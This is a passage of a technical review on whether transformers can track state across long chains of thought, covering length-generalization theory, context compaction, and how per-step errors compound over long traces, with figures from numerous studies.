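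For each step, the model needs the clause with the latest state and the clause that gives the action to apply to it. Both contain the same variable name, which attention can use to find them. When the researchers shuffled the clauses during testing, the attention still went to the right ones. The feed-forward part of the layer then applies the action to the state. It does this the same way at every step, so only the search gets harder as the problem gets longer.

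How far the learned trace extends depends on how many actions lead from one state to another. On the dial, only one action does, so to get from 2 to 5 the clause must add 3. For such tasks, Huang and colleagues prove that training on problems of one and two steps is enough to solve problems of up to about dᶜ steps, where d is the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The harder tasks track one object as it moves among several places. With five places, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements move the object from place 2 to place 5. For these tasks, the theorem guarantees only that a model trained on problems of a given length can solve problems twice as long. The guarantee applies again after a further round of training on the model's own traces.

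In the experiments, one-layer models trained on five steps were nearly perfect at 160 steps on the dial task. With five places, they worked only up to a few times the trained length. An answer counted as correct only if the model had written every step correctly by itself. These results are the main evidence that the harder task has a limit, because the theorem doesn't prove that a model must fail beyond twice the trained length.

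### How attention spreads over longer problems

The explanation that Huang and colleagues give is attention concentration, meaning how much of the attention goes to the two clauses that the step needs. Every other clause gets a little attention too, and longer problems have more of them. Suppose the irrelevant clauses together get a share ε of the attention in a short problem. If a longer problem has k times as many, and each still gets the same score, their share becomes

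$$\frac{k\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon+k\varepsilon}$$

With a hundred times as many irrelevant clauses, those clauses get half of the attention if ε is 1%, but only 0.1% if ε is 0.001%.

On tasks like the dial, training brings ε down to roughly 1/dᶜ, so a large vocabulary makes very long problems possible. On the harder tasks, the proof guarantees only that ε falls below some small constant. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to distractors, which are clauses that happen to lead to the right next state. If the model looks at the wrong rearrangement, but that one also moves the object from place 2 to place 5, the answer is still correct, and training does less to make the attention more precise.

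But coincidences alone can't explain the difference in the researchers' experiments. A randomly chosen rearrangement leads to the right place one time in five, and a randomly chosen clause on the dial adds the right number nearly as often, one time in six. The proof suggests another cause. When many actions lead to the same state, the feed-forward part learns to give the action much more weight than the current state, which makes it harder for training to keep attention balanced between the two relevant clauses. When the researchers tested the five-place models on 10 and 20 steps, attention to the clause with the right action fell as the problems got longer, while on the dial it stayed fairly steady.

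How far a trace can extend also depends on what it records as the state. *Transformers Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, a poster by Huang, Wen and colleagues on the same results, includes tracking the complete order of n objects among the easier tasks, because exactly one rearrangement turns any given order into any other. A trace that records the order of all five objects may therefore extend much further than one that records the place of a single object, even with the same list of rearrangements. However, the model would have to learn 14,400 cases instead of 600.

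### Why the two results are compatible

Kraus and colleagues' plain traces for the S5 task didn't extend well, even though they recorded the complete order of the objects. Those traces had no names for the individual steps. In Huang and colleagues' problems, every step has its own variable name, which works as a signpost. The list of names grows with d, and a problem can't have more steps than there are names. Kraus and colleagues point out that Huang and colleagues' theorem is therefore about a growing vocabulary, where the barrier doesn't apply.

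The format also avoids both operations that cause trouble. Each variable gets a value only once, so the model never has to find the latest of several values. It never has to copy a long string either.

For a model with a fixed vocabulary of d tokens, the guarantee holds for up to about dᶜ steps. If c were one half, a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens would cover about 100 steps. So training on short traces can take a transformer beyond TC0, but only as far as the size of its vocabulary allows.

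### Counting with special positional encodings

Jiang and colleagues get past the barrier without a growing vocabulary. Their transformer simulates a counter machine, which has a few counters instead of a tape and can only add to them, subtract from them and test whether they are zero. With three counters besides those that hold the input, such a machine can compute anything a Turing machine can.

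Each token of the trace names the operation the machine has just carried out. To get the current value of a counter, the model counts how often each operation occurs in the trace and adds up their effects. For parity, the counter starts at the number of ones, and the machine subtracts 2 for as long as it can. The number was even if the counter ends at zero and odd otherwise. The order of the tokens doesn't matter except for which one comes last, so a C-RASP program can write the trace.

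This works when only the number of each letter in the input matters. To handle order too, Jiang and colleagues add a relative positional encoding in which the length of the text so far, written in binary, determines which positions the model can single out. The model writes filler tokens until the text reaches a length that singles out the positions of a given letter. For the letter a in "aba", the pattern is 101. The encoding uses the digits after the leftmost zero, so the text must be at least 21 tokens long, which is 10101 in binary. An input of 20 letters takes more than two million tokens before the computation begins.

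In the experiments, models were trained on five tasks about numbers, including recognizing primes and checking multiplications, at lengths up to 100 and tested at lengths up to 300. When the input represented each number by repeating a letter, accuracy was at least 99.7% at every length, without any positional encoding. For binary numbers with the special encoding, accuracy was 100%. Without it, accuracy was between 64% and 95% at the trained lengths and below 0.5% at longer ones.

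These results agree closely with the theory, but Kraus and colleagues point out that nobody has yet used such an encoding to train a language model. Their own construction stays closer to the running time of an ordinary Turing machine.

### What the proofs leave out of real training

The idealized learner always finds the simplest model that fits all its examples, but gradient descent isn't guaranteed to do so. The proofs also give little information about how long the training instances need to be. The learner succeeds once they reach some length, but that length could be 30 or 30 million. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), C-RASP is the most predictive theory of length generalization so far, yet no general method can compute the necessary training length from a C-RASP program. Researchers have found a bound for a restricted version with finite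 precision, but it is exponential.

Huang and colleagues do analyse gradient descent, but they simplify the model in other ways. They train the feed-forward part and the attention in separate stages, and they fix most of the attention weights at zero. They give the model each clause as a single unit, so it doesn't have to learn which tokens belong together. The model represents each token with at least as many numbers as there are tokens in the vocabulary, far more than real models use. The theorem for the easier tasks requires the number of states to be no more than the logarithm of d. Under that condition, tracking all 120 orders of five objects would require a vocabulary of more than 10⁵² tokens. The experiments succeeded with far smaller vocabularies, so the condition probably reflects the method of proof more than what real models require.

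Real models have limited vocabularies, but they also read limited amounts of text. Kraus and colleagues note that signposts for half the positions in the context window are enough. A window of a million tokens would still need half a million signposts, and training would have to cover all of them. The ordinary numbers in their prompts are a more practical substitute, but a model builds large numbers from a limited set of digits or groups of digits. At unlimited length, such numbers would count as a fixed vocabulary again, and the barrier would return.

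Signposts are easier to supply as supervision than value-change traces, because a script can often add them without solving the problem, for instance by numbering the swaps in a list or the lines of a program. Value-change traces require someone to decide which values to track, which Kraus and colleagues concede can be tricky for real-world problems.

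## Lost state in long traces

The fifth premise is that the trace carries the state forward intact. Testing this requires defining what the trace must contain. A sufficient state is a record that, together with the remaining input, determines every later step. So if two histories leave the same record, the correct continuation must be the same after both, whatever input follows. Otherwise, a model that sees only the record will go wrong after at least one of them. *KVMem* (2026) applies this argument to the summaries that AI agents write of their own work, and concludes that no shortened record is guaranteed to keep everything an agent will need unless someone knows in advance what will matter.

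The definition also sets a minimum size for the state. Tracking parity takes one bit, and tracking the order of five objects takes seven. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps tossing a coin. If the agent may have to report any earlier toss, it must store another bit for every toss, so a record of fixed length will eventually be too short.

### Three ways to lose a variable

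The following program has five variables and five lines, and its answer is the final value of e.

| Line | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| a = a + b | 9 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| c = c + a | 9 | 7 | 13 | 1 | 6 |
| d = c − d | 9 | 7 | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| b = b + d | 9 | 19 | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| e = e + a | 9 | 19 | 13 | 12 | 15 |

Before the last line, a sufficient state consists of a = 9, e = 6 and the model's place in the program. The other three values no longer matter. But if the lines arrive one at a time, the model has to keep all five values because the last line could use any of them.

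The model may never write the state down. Suppose it skips the first result and goes straight to c = 13. At the last line it has to work out a again, and if it uses the current b instead of the original one, it gets a = 21 and e = 27. The model probably hasn't stored the right value internally. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that models gather the relevant information all at once at the last token, when the question becomes clear, rather than updating an unwritten state after each change.

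The model may also write the state and then fail to find it. The trace contains both a = 2 and a = 9, and a model that picks the older value answers 8. Theorists have identified this operation, finding the latest of several values, as unreliable on long texts.

Finally, a summary that replaces the trace may omit a value that a later step needs. Suppose only "b = 19, c = 13, d = 12, e = 6" remains after the fourth line. If a and c had both started at 3, the summary would be the same, but the answer would be 16 instead of 15. The summary therefore doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, however carefully the last step is done.

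### Misplaced elements in long puzzles

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested 12 models on eight kinds of task. In the main task, the model must rearrange 8, 12 or 16 elements into a given order by swapping neighbours, writing out the full order after every swap. Accuracy dropped below 50% once the shortest solution took between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model. GPT-4o solved 87.5% of the puzzles that needed at most 10 swaps and 6.6% of those that needed more than 50.

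The researchers also classified 2,847 failed traces from all eight tasks:

| Error | Share of failed traces |
|---|---|
| An element ends up in the wrong place | 35% |
| The model chooses a valid operation but carries it out wrongly | 27% |
| The model declares success too early | 21% |
| The model keeps returning to earlier states | 11% |
| The model writes an impossible state | 6% |

In one example of a misplaced element, the model has written 1 3 4 2 5 and is about to swap the second and third elements. The result should be 1 4 3 2 5, but the model writes 1 4 2 3 5, and the next step starts from this wrong order.

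Guo and colleagues take such errors as a sign that attention has a limited working memory. But the correct order was on the line just before the mistake, so the model had not lost the state. It made an error in copying five numbers or in swapping two of them. This error is also hard to distinguish from carrying out a valid operation wrongly, so the boundary between the two largest categories is unclear.

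The sample size doesn't quite fit the rest of the paper either. The researchers planned to take up to five traces from each of six depth ranges for each of 96 combinations of model and task, or at most 2,880 traces. That is exactly the number analysed plus the 33 excluded. But they also say that some tasks had no problems in the deepest ranges, and their tables give results for only 46 of the combinations. The 35% is therefore a rough indication at best.

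Accuracy may be falling for reasons other than lost state. The model has to find the swaps as well as carry them out, so it may be planning badly. Access to a search program raised accuracy on the longer puzzles from 17–42% to 76–94%, but the program does both the planning and the tracking, so the gain doesn't show which of them the model was getting wrong. The deeper puzzles also have larger states, because eight elements never need more than 28 swaps of neighbours and any puzzle that needs more has 12 or 16 elements. Llama 3.3 70B, at least, wasn't running out of context. Its traces averaged about 1,400 tokens, and cutting its context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 made almost no difference.

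### Counting records and recognizing duplicates

Scoring each part of a task separately shows more clearly what goes wrong. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, process a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model wrote a running count, copied a code and added two numbers. If the code had come up before, it had to report a duplicate instead of giving the code and the sum. The model's answers stayed in its context, and the whole ledger fitted in the context window.

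The model needs only the number in its last answer to continue the count, but it needs every earlier code to recognize duplicates, and these are scattered throughout the text. It never miscounted in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. Its risk of a first mistake about duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second.

The distance between a code and its repeat explains part of this. Repeats from 5 or 40 records earlier were no harder to catch late in the ledger than early on. But in the second half, the model missed 20 of 80 repeats from 150 records earlier, and 8 of 80 from 300 records earlier. It also reported 39 new codes as duplicates, compared with one in the first half. All the codes were still in the text, so the state was available, but the model didn't always find it.

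Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The count now went wrong in all 20 runs, and about 63% of the answers contained a wrong count. The error rate for codes and sums didn't clearly change (0.58% of steps with the block, 0.77% without it). A different block, which listed the codes seen so far, cut mistakes about duplicates by roughly three quarters in the main set of runs, but the count again went wrong in every run. Text that makes one part of the state easier to find can therefore disrupt another.

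To find out what the count depends on, Serval changed one of the model's earlier answers so that the count was 10 too high. The model could have noticed the error by counting the messages, but it continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message came with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps.

Such reminders also helped with the irrelevant blocks. Over 200 steps, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder and in none with a reminder before every message. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reminders, 19 runs failed. A single reminder after the first mistake was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never got back to the correct count, and four recovered for a while before going wrong again.

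The reminders came from a program that always had the correct count, and a real system would need its own source for that count. Serval also warns against applying the result to harder kinds of state, since updating a count only requires adding 1. The tests used one family of models with its reasoning mode switched off.

### Carrying four numbers through MD5

The MD5 algorithm turns a message into a 128-bit fingerprint called a digest. It runs 64 rounds on four 32-bit numbers, a, b, c and d. Each round computes a new b, while the old b becomes c, the old c becomes d, and the old d becomes a. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, work through the whole procedure. In the basic version, exact tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order with the right numbers in each. It needed the four numbers,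 the round number and the message, which stays the same throughout.

On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a digest got it right. Another 71 runs produced no digest, so only a fifth of all 105 runs succeeded, although some of the failures were aborted development runs. On a second provider's servers, no run with the same model gave a correct digest.

Success depended most on keeping the model's reasoning from earlier turns in its context. Runs failed without it, even though the model could still have read the state from the tool call inputs, which include all four numbers. Moving the same reasoning into the model's visible messages didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. The model apparently couldn't use the state there, perhaps because it had learned in training to look for its notes elsewhere.

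In the harder version, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic, with a majority vote among three attempts. Voting removed most of the arithmetic errors, but runs still failed if the main model had already lost the state. The main model's most common mistake was to mislabel the four numbers at the end of a round. In seven of the longer runs, it lost its place in the procedure, which is also part of the state, and skipped rounds 40 to 47. None of these runs succeeded.

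Pai and Xian, who work at a tooling company, conclude that models could run long, exact procedures such as closing a company's accounts. Guo and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, that a limit in models' architecture means they need outside tools beyond a few dozen steps. Both conclusions go beyond what the experiments show. The evidence for an architectural limit includes fine-tuning, which raised accuracy on the longer puzzles by only 0.9 points, but the researchers fine-tuned only one model, with 8 billion parameters. The MD5 model received complete instructions that specified exactly which numbers to carry, whereas in accounting someone has to work out which figures will matter later. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) suggests that problems of intermediate difficulty may represent real tasks better than the hardest ones, such as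 the S5 task, which have received most of the attention.

### Keeping only a bounded state

The state is hard to find in a long trace partly because the trace contains so much else. One remedy is to periodically delete everything except the state. Many AI agents use a similar method called context compaction. When the text approaches the limit of the context window, the model writes a summary and continues from that, sometimes with the last few messages attached.

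Brösamle and Eckstein prove that a transformer can compute anything a Turing machine can in this way. At the end of each segment, their transformer writes out the machine's complete configuration, including the contents of the tape and the position of the head. The next segment starts from this summary alone. If the machine takes t steps and uses s cells of tape, the length of each segment is proportional to s, and the total length of the segments is proportional to t plus the length of the input. The model's depth and width need to grow only with the logarithm of s, whereas with an ordinary trace they would need to grow with the logarithm of t.

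The difference can be enormous. A 20-bit counter goes through about a million values but never needs more than 20 cells.

If the model writes a 200-token summary of its state after every 10 tokens of work, the text becomes 21 times as long. If it writes one after every 200 tokens of work, the text only doubles. If it waits much longer than that, the segments between summaries become longer than the state requires.

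### Sudoku searches of several million tokens

To check whether training can find such a model, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a search program for Sudoku. The program picks the empty cell with the fewest possible digits, tries the lowest digit and continues. When it reaches a contradiction, it goes back to the latest choice that still has an untried digit. After about every 512 tokens of search, the model wrote a summary listing the digits given in the puzzle and, for each choice the search still relied on, the digits that remained possible.

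Suppose a cell can be 3 or 8, and after 2,000 tokens the model derives a contradiction from 3. From then on, the summary lists only 8 for that cell. Nothing else about those 2,000 tokens matters for the rest of the search. Since the grid has only 81 cells, the summary stays short however long the search takes.

An 85-million-parameter model trained on puzzles whose complete traces had at most 4,096 tokens solved 99.96% of 10,000 randomly chosen test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, which take 1 million to 9 million tokens each. These long searches consisted of many short segments, each similar in kind and length to those the model had trained on. Smaller models with ordinary traces failed on puzzles that needed far more tokens than those in training.

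This is the repeated-step argument working at a very large scale, but it holds only if hard instances need no more memory than easy ones. Recognizing duplicates in Serval's ledger doesn't meet this condition, because the list of codes grows with every new record.

Whoever writes the summary also has to know what it should contain. In the Sudoku experiment, a program wrote all the training summaries. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) describes how a model can learn this by reinforcement learning. The model reasons in chunks of, for example, 8,000 tokens, and carries only a short piece of text from each chunk into the next. Training rewards the model for solving the problem, so it learns to write what it will need later. But as *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) points out, compressing a history doesn't by itself produce a sufficient state.

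### What a wrong summary costs

In an ordinary trace, the earlier text is still there after a mistake, so the model can in principle go back and correct the error. After compaction, the summary is the only record of what came before. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that later summaries must also rely on it, so an error can pass from one to the next.

If a Sudoku summary lists a digit that the search has already ruled out, the model only repeats some work. Leaving out a digit that the model hasn't tried is worse, because the search may miss the only branch that contains the solution, and nothing in the remaining text shows that the digit was possible. The hardest puzzles took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 summaries each, so the model must have made this second kind of mistake very rarely.

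Agents have no such exact format for their summaries. In an example from *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), a summary written at a fixed interval interrupted a research task and erased four facts the agent had verified, so the agent had to guess. *CompactionRL* (2026) kept the same model on the task, changed only the model writing the summaries, and found that success depended on their quality.

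According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), an agent's goal and progress usually survive summarization because the agent can read its files again. Some of the rules it was given exist only in the conversation, and are lost once a summary omits them. *You don't need long context* suggests that an agent could store the full history outside its context and look things up when necessary. But the agent would have to suspect that a forgotten rule existed before it could look it up.

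## How step errors add up

Even a trace that carries its whole state forward can go wrong, because each step has some chance of producing the wrong next state. The sixth premise is that these errors stay rare or that the model corrects them. How rare they must be depends on the length of the trace.

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. Two steps both succeed with probability p², and T steps all succeed with probability

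$$P(\text{all } T \text{ steps right}) = p^T$$

The horizon length is the number of steps at which this probability has fallen to some chosen level s. Setting pᵀ equal to s and taking logarithms gives

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

When per-step accuracy is close to 100%, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps.

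| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success | Discs in the Tower of Hanoi at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 | 9 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 | 12 |

People who can't check the answer to a hard instance need reliability closer to that in the 99% column, where the horizons are about 69 times shorter. The last column shows that a longer horizon doesn't always make much larger problems solvable. As *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) notes, the Tower of Hanoi with N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so making a tenth as many errors allows only three more discs.

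### LeCun's argument and the reply

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula in March 2023 to argue that language models that write one token at a time are doomed. In his version, e is the probability that a token leaves the tree of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces a post in which he wrote that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem. He was still making the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

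*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) starts from the same formula and draws a much more hopeful conclusion. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times longer. Near p = 1, a gain of Δp adds about 0.69 · Δp/(1 − p)² steps to the horizon. For the horizon to double from 100 steps to 200, then 400, then 800, accuracy has to rise from 99.31% to 99.65%, then 99.83%, then 99.91%. These gains are so small that someone who tested only single steps would think progress had almost stopped.

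The two sides agree about the mathematics. For any fixed p below 1, the chance of success approaches zero as the trace gets longer, and for any fixed length, it approaches 1 as p does. Since real tasks have a finite length, the reply is more useful for judging whether a model can do a particular task.

LeCun also counts tokens rather than steps. If a step takes 20 tokens and each has a 0.01% chance of being fatally wrong, the step fails about 0.2% of the time. But many tokens in a trace are easy to predict or have acceptable alternatives, so using the same error rate e for all of them is a crude simplification. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) instead groups tokens by how much they depend on distant parts of the text.

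### What the formula needs to be true

LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, which Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* For traces without any error, however, the calculation doesn't need independence:

$$P(\text{all right}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ right} \mid \text{all earlier steps right})$$

A trace has already failed after its first mistake, so later mistakes don't change the share of traces with no errors. In their long puzzles, Guo and colleagues found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error. The higher rate only adds errors to traces that are already wrong.

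For a given average error rate, clustering makes perfect traces more common. If 100 errors fall independently across 100 traces of 100 steps each, about 37 traces have none. If the errors come in groups of five within a trace, at most 20 traces contain any error, so at least 80 are perfect. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* and *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) both claim the opposite, that success falls below pᵀ when one error makes later errors more likely. This is wrong if success means a trace with no errors. Such a dependence lowers success only where the model could otherwise have recovered from the first error.

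The assumption of constant accuracy matters much more. Suppose the error rate is 0.01% at the first step and rises by 0.01 percentage points with each further step. Extrapolating from the first step gives a horizon of 6,931 steps, but half of the traces contain an error by about step 117. Serval warns that the share of error-free traces declines whether the error rate is constant or rising. He therefore measures the hazard, the error rate at each step among traces that are still correct.

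The hazard may rise partly because earlier findings become harder to use as the text grows. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) represents this as a factor that lowers the accuracy of later steps. Its remedy is to repeat the important findings close to the current step, which keeps the factor constant.

Chapra and colleagues tested the formula directly in 6,000 trials, with five models that don't reason at length before answering. In one task the model updates seven variables, and in another it applies rotations, swaps and shifts to a 3 × 3 grid. The researchers fitted a single value of p to each model's results on each task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was 98.7% on the variables and 92.9% on the grid, which gives these predictions:

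| Steps | Variables, predicted | Variables, measured | Grid, predicted | Grid, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 98% | 69% | 58% |
| 10 | 88% | 90% | 48% | 25% |
| 25 | 72% | 80% | 16% | 20% |
| 50 | 52% | 55% | 3% | 10% |

The formula fits the variables well but not the grid, though Chapra and colleagues say it fits without exception. On the grid, accuracy drops much faster than predicted and then levels off. This could happen if some instances are harder than others, since the hard ones fail within a few steps and mostly easy ones remain. Some answers were also right despite an incorrect step in the trace (14.5% of correct answers across the whole benchmark).

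### A running sum with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues studied how accuracy changes over a long task when the model is given the knowledge and the plan, and only has to carry the plan out. The knowledge is a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. The plan is a list of words. In every turn, the model receives one or more of them and must add their values to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, the total is −39.

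The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving them one word per turn and asking for the total without a reasoning trace. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, and this is well below the model's accuracy on the first turn. Larger models went considerably longer than smaller ones before making a mistake, even though the task needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

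Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so inherited errors alone don't explain the decline. Difficulty with the separate operations doesn't explain it either, since models were nearly perfect at looking up words alone and at adding pairs of numbers alone. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, they did much better than on the full task, but their accuracy still declined slowly.

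### Self-conditioning

The decline has two possible causes, which normally occur together: the text gets longer with every turn, and it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further when a history of the same length contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Scale helped with length but not with self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

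This may happen because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. The same tendency helps when a prompt contains correct worked examples.

A self-conditioned model makes new mistakes as well as carrying a wrong state forward. Serval's model only did the latter. After he raised its count by 10, every later count was wrong, but each one followed correctly from the one before it.

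Models that reason before answering largely avoided the problem. With thinking mode on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains such models to solve the task instead of continuing the text. Another reason may be that the set-up deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The traces also didn't refer to earlier answers, so the models presumably added up the words again from the start. The experiment didn't test whether reasoning models resist their earlier mistakes in a single long trace, where those mistakes stay in the text.

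Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when prompted to reason step by step. Asking models to check their previous total at every turn did not solve the problem either. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context window sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Showing the model only the most recent turns did work, but only because a running sum needs just the latest total.

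The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in published failures of AI agents. They estimate that failures resembling it made up about 20% of failures on a benchmark of general questions, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a benchmark of simulated household tasks. These figures are weak evidence because they include agents that repeated a mistake or got stuck in a loop, which can also happen when the original cause of the mistake is still there.

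### How many steps models completed in 2025

In another test, the models received all the words at once and could write a trace before giving the total. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list on which each model was right at least 80% of the time. The last column converts their results into a constant error rate per step:

| Model (2025) | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate per step |
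|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Over 100 | Under 0.22% |

Without a chain of thought, even the largest models tested this way failed on lists of more than about six words. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1, couldn't reliably handle four. If the error rate were constant, the horizons at 50% success would be about three times those in the table, or nearly 6,800 steps for GPT-5.

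These figures come from only 20 to 50 lists per model. Addition is also in TC0, so a model could in principle learn to add many numbers in one pass instead of one at a time. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which theorists think are harder to compute in parallel. Models without a trace couldn't reliably multiply even two matrices, while models with a trace did substantially better.

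Nobody seems to have published the same count for the models of 2026, which may well get much further. On other tasks, their performance still falls with length. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for working 3D scenes. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as much at 13 steps as on short sequences, and so did Claude Fable 5.1 when it ran in Anthropic's coding tool. Astra declined least in OpenAI's coding tool. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take less than 45 minutes, but no model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes. Neither result provides an error rate per step, because the longer tasks probably also contain harder steps.

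### Errors that stay small and errors that grow

The formula assumes that any error ruins the final answer. But in many calculations an answer can be slightly wrong, and the effect depends on whether later steps shrink or enlarge the error. Zhang and colleagues analyse this as trajectory-mismatch risk, the part of the final error that arises because earlier mistakes lead the model to a different final question.

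Their bound uses four quantities:

- d is the largest distance between the model's answer and the correct answer to the same question.
- φ limits how much the model's answer can change when the question changes by one unit.
- δ limits how much the next question can change when the earlier questions and answers each change by one unit.
- λ does the same for the loss, the measure of how bad a wrong final answer is.

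For a trace of K questions, they prove that

$$\text{trajectory-mismatch risk} \le \frac{\lambda\varphi\delta}{2}\,\alpha_K\, d$$

where the amplification factor, in the simplest case, is

$$\alpha_K = 1 + \varphi\delta + (\varphi\delta)^2 + \dots + (\varphi\delta)^{K-2}$$

Each new error is multiplied by φδ at every later step, so everything depends on whether this product is below, equal to or above 1. In the following examples, each question takes over the last answer unchanged (δ = 1), and the model's answer to each question is always 1 too high:

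| Correct step | φ | Total error after 1, 2 and 3 steps | After 10 steps | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the number | ½ | 1, 1.5, 1.75 | Just under 2 | Bounded |
| Add the next number | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 10 | Linear |
| Double the number | 2 | 1, 3, 7 | 1,023 | Exponential |

An error that grows exponentially can still be small relative to the answer. Starting from 100, ten doublings give 102,400, so an error of 1,023 is only about 1% of the answer. Whether an error of that size matters depends on the loss.

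Even when φδ is below 1, the error can grow exponentially if δ is above 1. A new question can depend directly on an earlier one, so an error in the earlier question can grow by a factor of δ without passing through the model's answer, which would have shrunk it because φ is below 1.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that all three kinds of stability are necessary. If any one of the model's answers, the rule for choosing the next question or the loss can jump after a tiny change in its input, trajectory-mismatch risk can be as large as the loss allows. This can happen even if every answer is extremely close to the correct one and the model would answer the correct final question perfectly. For example, a tax calculation might use a different procedure for incomes of 50,000 or more. If a model calculates an income of 49,999.99 instead of 50,000, all its later questions may be wrong.

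The bound is not useful for parity or the S5 task. A state in these tasks is either right or wrong, so d is at its maximum if the model gets even one question wrong. The bound is then consistent with the model failing on every long instance. For such tasks, the probability of an error matters more than its size.

### Repairing an error within a trace

A later step can repair an error if the information needed for the correct value is still available. One method of finding the square root of 2 starts from a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with the average of x and 2/x. From 1.5 it goes to 1.4167 and then 1.4142. If the model mistakenly writes 1.6 instead of 1.4167, the next two values are 1.425 and 1.4143, so the error almost disappears. The method recovers because every step uses the original number 2 again, and the guess only affects how long the method takes.

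*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a model that repeatedly improves its estimate of the coefficients of a linear equation. At every step, the model compares its estimate with the examples in the prompt and applies the same learned correction. With enough training tasks and enough examples, the error shrinks towards zero. If the prompt contains too few examples to determine the coefficients, the error levels off. If the model trained on too few tasks, its corrections can overshoot, so that more steps make the estimate worse.

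Parity has no such pull towards the right answer, because only a second slip can flip a wrong state back. If each step independently flips the state by mistake with probability ε, the final answer is right with probability

$$\frac{1 + (1-2\varepsilon)^T}{2}$$

With ε at 1% and 69 steps, the final answer is correct 62% of the time, although only half of the traces are free of errors. On very long strings, accuracy approaches 50%, the same as guessing. A model could also repair the trace deliberately by recounting the string, but it would first have to identify a possible error.

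A common objection to LeCun is that a model can notice and correct its own mistakes. A comment on the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that the chance of being wrong can therefore go down as the text gets longer. The objection refutes the claim that errors can never be undone, but it doesn't establish that models undo them often enough. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, treats this as an empirical question, since the algebra is correct and only the assumptions are in doubt.

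Even occasional repair would make a large difference. Suppose a correct state becomes wrong with probability ε at each step, and the model restores a wrong state with probability r. In the long run, the share of correct states approaches

$$\frac{r}{r+\varepsilon}$$

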